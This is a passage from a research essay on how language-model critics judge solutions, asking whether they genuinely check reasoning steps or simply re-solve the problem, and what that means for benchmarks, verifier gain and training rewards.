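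The experiment also treats GPT-5.4's judgements as the truth, so if GPT-5.4 makes the same mistake as a critic, the critic's wrong judgement counts as correct. GPT-5.4 is much stronger than GPT-3.5, so its judgements are probably good enough for a rough comparison on these questions. It rated at least 96.7% of the answers by each of the four strongest models as correct, so most of the questions were too hard for GPT-3.5 but not for stronger models. The experiment therefore can't show how well the method would work on questions that no available model can answer.

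Marro and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 as a judge of other models' disputes, and using it in place of the human judges left the ranking of the eight models unchanged. But its reasoning was poor in one dispute that they reproduce. A critic pointed out that an answer had confused two mathematical norms, and the model defending the answer admitted the mistake. GPT-3.5 then ruled for the defender because the defender had acknowledged the error. A ranking can stay the same despite some bad judgements if the differences between models are large.

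*FindTheFlaws* instead relies on experts in each subject, who either confirmed that a long solution was correct or marked its specific errors. Its five datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban. The models' performance as critics varied widely between datasets, and experts did better than the best model tested on some tasks. The datasets are useful for studying weak critics of strong solvers, but a critic that finds a task difficult may still be able to solve the problem, so researchers have to test that separately for each critic.

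### Keeping only the problems the critic fails

The simplest way to find problems a critic cannot solve is to have it attempt each one repeatedly, without seeing a solution, and keep only those it never solves. In the re-solver model, *s* is then 0 and balanced accuracy is (1 − *c*)/2. With *c* at 0.1, a re-solving critic scores 0.45, which is below chance, because it rejects 90% of wrong solutions but also every correct one.

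A score well above 0.5 would therefore be evidence that the critic could do more than compare answers. It might have checked the steps or relied on style. Zhou and colleagues found a plateau near 0.65 on hard problems, but this is less clear evidence because those problems were hard for the models on average, and each critic could still solve some of them.

With only one attempt per problem, the filter would keep many problems that the critic can solve. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time has an 80% chance of failing it once, an 11% chance of failing ten times in a row and a 1% chance of failing 20 times in a row.

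Xi and colleagues used a related filter for inserted errors. They discarded an error if the model that inserted it rated it too easy or found it when rereading the altered paper. This left 39% of Gemini's errors and only 7% of GPT 5's. But on the finished test, GPT 5 found 30.9% of its own surviving errors. The final test accepted looser matches, which may explain some of this. Even so, GPT 5 could clearly find some errors that it had missed before.

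The filter didn't seem to put GPT 5 at a special disadvantage either, because the GPT 5 errors that survived it were apparently harder for other critics too. GPT 5 found 44.0% of Gemini's errors, and its success rate on its own errors was about 30% lower. DeepSeek played no part in the filtering, but its success rate fell by a similar proportion, from 39.3% on Gemini's errors to 28.3% on GPT 5's.

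When researchers filter problems separately for each critic, every critic gets a different test. A strong critic is left with harder problems than a weak one, so it could get a lower score even if it checks reasoning better. Researchers could compare critics on only the problems that none of them can solve, but that set would be smaller and would shrink further each time they added a stronger model.

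The filter also raises the share of problems whose official answer is wrong. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 problems, 20 of them mislabelled. A model that solves 90% of the correctly labelled problems will fail 98 of them and all 20 mislabelled ones, so 17% of the remaining set is mislabelled. If the model improves to 99%, it fails only about ten correctly labelled problems, and two-thirds of the remaining set is mislabelled.

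A critic that reasons correctly about those problems will then lose marks, because the benchmark labels correct solutions as wrong and solutions that match the key's wrong answer as correct. Experts would need to recheck the problems that pass the filter. They could start with those on which the model repeatedly gives the same answer that the key marks as wrong, since that answer may be right.

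## When is re-solving a sound way to check a solution?

Working out the answer separately is a sound check on problems the critic can solve, but it scores below chance on problems the critic can't solve. Suppose a solver gets 70% of problems right, and an equally good critic attempts the same problems independently. Both are right on 49% of the problems and both are wrong on 9%. If the chance *c* that two wrong answers match is 0.1, they give the same wrong answer on only 0.9% of the problems. When the two agree, they are therefore right about 98% of the time.

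Re-solving works as a check only if the attempts are independent. If the critic makes the same mistakes as the solver, the two always agree, and the chance that their answer is right stays at 70%.

Developers often use a critic to choose among many solutions that a model has written to the same problem, and re-solving suits this use too. If the user wants only the final answer, Solution B from the ticket problem is a good choice, even though a step checker would reject it. But a re-solving critic already has its own answer, and the developer could often do as well by giving the user that answer, so the sampled solutions serve mainly as a second opinion on it.

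### Solving the problem before reading the answer

An early experiment suggests that the critic should solve the problem before it sees anyone else's attempt. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare answers to ten mathematics questions from two weak models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, for a total of 20 judgements. The table shows how often it called a wrong answer correct.

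| What GPT-4 did | Failures |
|---|---|
| Judged the answers with the default prompt | 14 of 20 |
| Solved the problem first, with both answers in the prompt | 6 of 20 |
| Judged with a reference answer it had written separately | 3 of 20 |

The reference answer came from GPT-4 itself, so it contained nothing that GPT-4 couldn't work out alone. In one elementary problem, GPT-4 got the right answer when asked separately but misjudged the two answers it was shown. Even when the prompt told it to solve the problem before grading, it often made the same mistake as the answers it was judging. In the re-solver model, reading the solution first raises *c*.

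With only ten questions, the difference between six failures and three could easily be chance. The count also leaves out right answers that GPT-4 rejected, the mistake a faulty reference would cause.

Later tests of critics that write their own answer first, including Zhou and colleagues' test and Tan and colleagues' JudgeBench, have mostly used the weaker arrangement, with the solution already in the prompt. GPT-4o scored better on JudgeBench with the longer prompt, but re-solving may not explain all of the improvement, because that prompt also asked for an analysis of both responses. Even with that prompt, GPT-4o judged only 54.1% of the reasoning pairs and 50.6% of the knowledge pairs correctly, far below its score in mathematics.

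### When the critic and the solver make the same mistakes

A critic that has never seen the solution can still repeat its mistake if the two models reason in similar ways. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan et al., 2025) tested this with 37 open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families on nine sets of problems. It estimated how much more often answers would be right if a program sampled solutions until the critic accepted one, compared with using the solver alone.

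Let *p* be the solver's accuracy, *t* the critic's acceptance rate on correct solutions and *f* its acceptance rate on wrong ones. Precision, the share of accepted solutions that are correct, is *pt*/[*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*]. Lu and colleagues call precision minus *p* the verifier gain. For a re-solver, *t* is *s* and *f* is (1 − *s*)*c*. The two independent 70% models above would have a gain of 28 points, and the two that always agree would have none.

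The researchers compared models judging their own solutions, solutions from other models in their family, and solutions from other families. Gains were smallest when models judged their own solutions and largest when they judged solutions from other families. Better solvers also accepted more of the wrong solutions from themselves or their own family, but slightly fewer of those from other families.

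Training for reasoning raised solving accuracy by an average of 35.4% for the Qwen3 models and 8.2% for the Qwen2.5 models. Afterwards, models in both families accepted more of their own wrong solutions and gained less from judging their own solutions, but they became more useful as critics of other families' solutions.

Some direct evidence supports shared mistakes as one explanation. In a comparison of 12 models, critics accepted more wrong solutions when the solver's writing resembled their own. Across model families, gains also fell as similarity rose. Within families, gains were only weakly related to similarity, and on one measure they rose very slightly with it.

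Strong models may also have less left to correct. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's. If a model has already checked its work while solving, checking it again may add little.

The comparison also favors judging other models because weaker solvers have more room to improve. A solver that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points from any critic, while one that is right 40% of the time can gain up to 60. A strong model that judges itself is always judging a strong solver, whose mistakes may also be harder to see, while its average over other families includes much weaker solvers.

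Verifier gain can itself be misleading when problems vary in difficulty. Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard, and that the solver and the critic each solve 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, with *c* at 0.5. Two-thirds of accepted solutions would be correct, compared with half of all solutions, a gain of 17 points. But the sampling program has to answer every problem, and it would be right on 99% of the easy ones and 2% of the hard ones. That is about 51% overall, so the real gain is about one point.

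Lu and colleagues compared their measure with actual resampling, and the correlation grew stronger as attempts increased from three to ten. This supports using the measure to rank pairs of models, but a correlation doesn't show that the measured gains are the right size.

The critics in the study had to judge whether the answer was accurate and the reasoning sound, and their prompt neither required nor forbade re-solving the problem. The study therefore shows when a second model helps, but not how it reached its verdicts.

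### Tasks where checking and solving are the same

For some tasks, re-solving is almost the only way to check an answer. Gains in the same study were lower for questions about general or scientific knowledge than for Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics. A critic can check a completed Sudoku for repeated numbers without solving the puzzle, but to check a bare factual claim it needs to know the fact, in which case it could have answered the question itself.

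Matrix multiplication has a checking shortcut, although Lu and colleagues group it with the tasks that have none. To test whether *AB* = *C*, a critic can multiply a vector of random numbers by *B* and then by *A*, and compare the result with *C* times the same vector. A wrong *C* will usually fail this test. The test saves little work for the study's four-by-four matrices, but for large ones it takes far less computation than finding the product again.

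### What a person can do with the verdict

Re-solving does little to help someone who has to review the solution. In the cosine problem from ProcessBench, a re-solving critic might report that the answer should be 152. A reviewer who can't solve the problem then has two conflicting answers and no way to choose between them. If the critic includes its own derivation, the reviewer has two arguments to check instead of one.

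A step checker can instead point to the false claim that cos 208° equals cos(−28°). A reviewer can confirm with a calculator that the first is about −0.88 and the second about 0.88, without having to trust the critic or know how to finish the problem.

A reviewer is worst off when neither they nor the critic can solve the problem. Reviewers who defer to a re-solving critic will then discard good work on the problems where they most need help.

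### Discouraging critics from re-solving

Critics sometimes re-solve the problem even when the prompt asks for a step-by-step critique. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) gave four open reasoning models solutions from the two Olympiad-level parts of ProcessBench and asked for a comment on each step, then a yes-or-no verdict. Many outputs contained no usable verdict. In some of these, the model had tried to solve the problem from scratch, a habit the researchers think probably came from its training. In others, it had repeated itself or run out of space.

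In one transcript, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B checks a 16-step solution for the value of the infinite fraction 1 + 1/(1 + 2/(1 + 1/(1 + 2/(1 + …)))). It finds that step 6 multiplies out an equation wrongly and concludes that everything from there on is flawed. That is enough for a verdict, but the model goes on to calculate the value itself. Its algebra gives √2, which is right, but a faulty numerical estimate gives 1 + √2, and the model gets stuck in a loop, alternating between the two.

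In another transcript, the same model relies on an answer it hadn't worked out. It flags several steps of a geometry solution as doubtful, then accepts the solution because it "arrives at the correct answer". Khalifa and colleagues class this verdict as wrong.

To train better critics, the team had QwQ-32B-Preview critique solutions from PRM800K. They kept 1,000 critiques that followed the required format, weren't too long and agreed with the human labels on the steps. They then trained all four models on these critiques. The table gives the results on the OlympiadBench part of ProcessBench.

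| Model | F1 before | Unusable outputs before | F1 after | Unusable outputs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 5.0 | 51.4% | 76.3 | 1.4% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 44.8 | 18.2% | 73.4 | 1.1% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 72.8 | 13.3% | 87.3 | 2.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.6 | 7.9% | 73.1 | 15.1% |

These F1 scores are for yes-or-no verdicts, so they aren't comparable with the usual ProcessBench scores, which require the critic to identify the step with the error. Some of the improvement came from more outputs containing a usable verdict. But QwQ's score rose by 22.5 points even though its share of unusable outputs nearly doubled, so the training must have improved its verdicts too.

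Changing the prompt had much of the same effect on QwQ. Asking for the first wrong step before the verdict raised its F1 from 50.6 to 65.4 without any training. The same change raised R1-Qwen-14B's F1 by only about five points.

In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) told their baseline critics to inspect the solution step by step and not to re-solve the problem, except for a single small derivation where necessary. But they also told the critics to use an "Expected Answer" to find any wrong step, and the published prompt template doesn't include one. A critic that tried to follow the second instruction would have to work out the answer itself.

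The team's own critics are allowed to re-solve the problem. One works forward from the premises and another works backward from the conclusion. Both can run Python, which they could use to check a line or calculate the whole answer. When choosing among 128 solutions to each MATH-500 problem, the trained critic picked a right answer 79.0% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the baseline critic built on the same model, Qwen3-4B. The two critics differ in prompt, tools, number of turns and training, so this comparison can't attribute the gain to any one of them.

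Neither paper isolates the effect of discouraging re-solving. Khalifa and colleagues don't count re-solving separately from other failures, so their training may have reduced it or improved the critics in other ways. Zhang and colleagues tested their system without one of the two critics, without Python and without some of the training, but never without the ban on re-solving. Running one critic with and without the sentence that bans re-solving would be a much cleaner comparison, especially on correct solutions to problems the critic can't solve.

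### Does rewarding verdicts teach critics to re-solve?

Training could also push critics toward re-solving. If developers reward a critic only for correct verdicts, re-solving earns as much reward as careful reading when both lead to the same verdict, and more when re-solving is more reliable.

AgentV-RL uses a reward of this kind. A critique earns 1 point if its verdict matches the label and loses 1 point if it doesn't. The critic writes eight critiques of each solution, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If half the solutions are correct, a re-solving critic with *s* = 0.95 and *c* = 0.1 would average about 0.95 points and a step checker that gets 90% of its verdicts right would average 0.80, so training would favor re-solving.

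On harder problems, checking the steps can earn more than re-solving. If the critic solves only 30% of them, re-solving earns about 0.23 points, while a step checker that gets 70% of its verdicts right earns 0.40. So verdict rewards should teach re-solving mainly when the critic can solve most of the training problems.

Labels based on final answers would strengthen the effect, because a critic would lose a point for correctly objecting to flawed reasoning that led to a right answer. Labels from people who read the steps would remove this penalty, but on most solutions a critic that re-solves the problem would still score as well as one that checks the steps.

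The closest evidence comes from Khalifa and colleagues, who compared two ways of selecting critiques for training. The first kept 65,000 critiques whose step labels matched the human labels. The second required only that a critique's label for the last step match whether the final answer was right, and it kept 128,000. The critic trained on the second set was substantially worse at guiding a search for solutions to MATH-500 problems, despite having almost twice as many examples.

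We would expect this if selecting by the outcome taught the critic to re-solve. During the search, the critic has to judge unfinished solutions, which have no final answer to compare with its own. But the second method also keeps critiques that reach the right verdict while making false claims about the steps. Training on those critiques would harm a critic whether or not it re-solved. The critics also learned by imitating selected examples, which may affect them differently from training with a reward.

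Researchers could test this directly by training copies of the same critic on the same solutions with different rewards. One copy would earn a reward just for a correct verdict, while another would also have to name the first wrong step. To separate the effect of the reward from that of the labels, researchers could repeat the training with two sets of verdict labels, one based on final answers and one from people who had read the reasoning.

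They would then need to test the copies on problems that the critic can and can't solve, and on solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. If verdict rewards teach re-solving, the copy trained only on verdicts should improve mostly on problems it can solve. It should also accept more of the solutions with wrong reasoning and reject more of the correct solutions to problems it can't solve. Neither paper reports these measurements, so the hypothesis remains plausible but unproven.

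### What is the score for?

Most of the disagreement about re-solving comes from using one score for different purposes. Re-solving is legitimate if a developer wants a critic to choose final answers, and the score should then be the share of right answers that the critic helps to select. Lu and colleagues' results suggest trying a critic from a different family, and the 2023 experiment suggests having it solve the problem before it sees the solution.

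Re-solving is less obviously sound when the critic's job is to give feedback. After one round of feedback from Zhang and colleagues' trained critic, a weaker model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from under 50% to 84.2%. If the feedback gave away the answers, it would still be useful to someone who only wanted answers, but the gain would be poor evidence that the critic could explain what was wrong with the original solutions.

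If a critic will help people review reasoning, or reward another model for sound reasoning, its score has to measure whether it can find a fault without already having the right answer. Correct verdicts on problems the critic can solve don't show this, however many there are.
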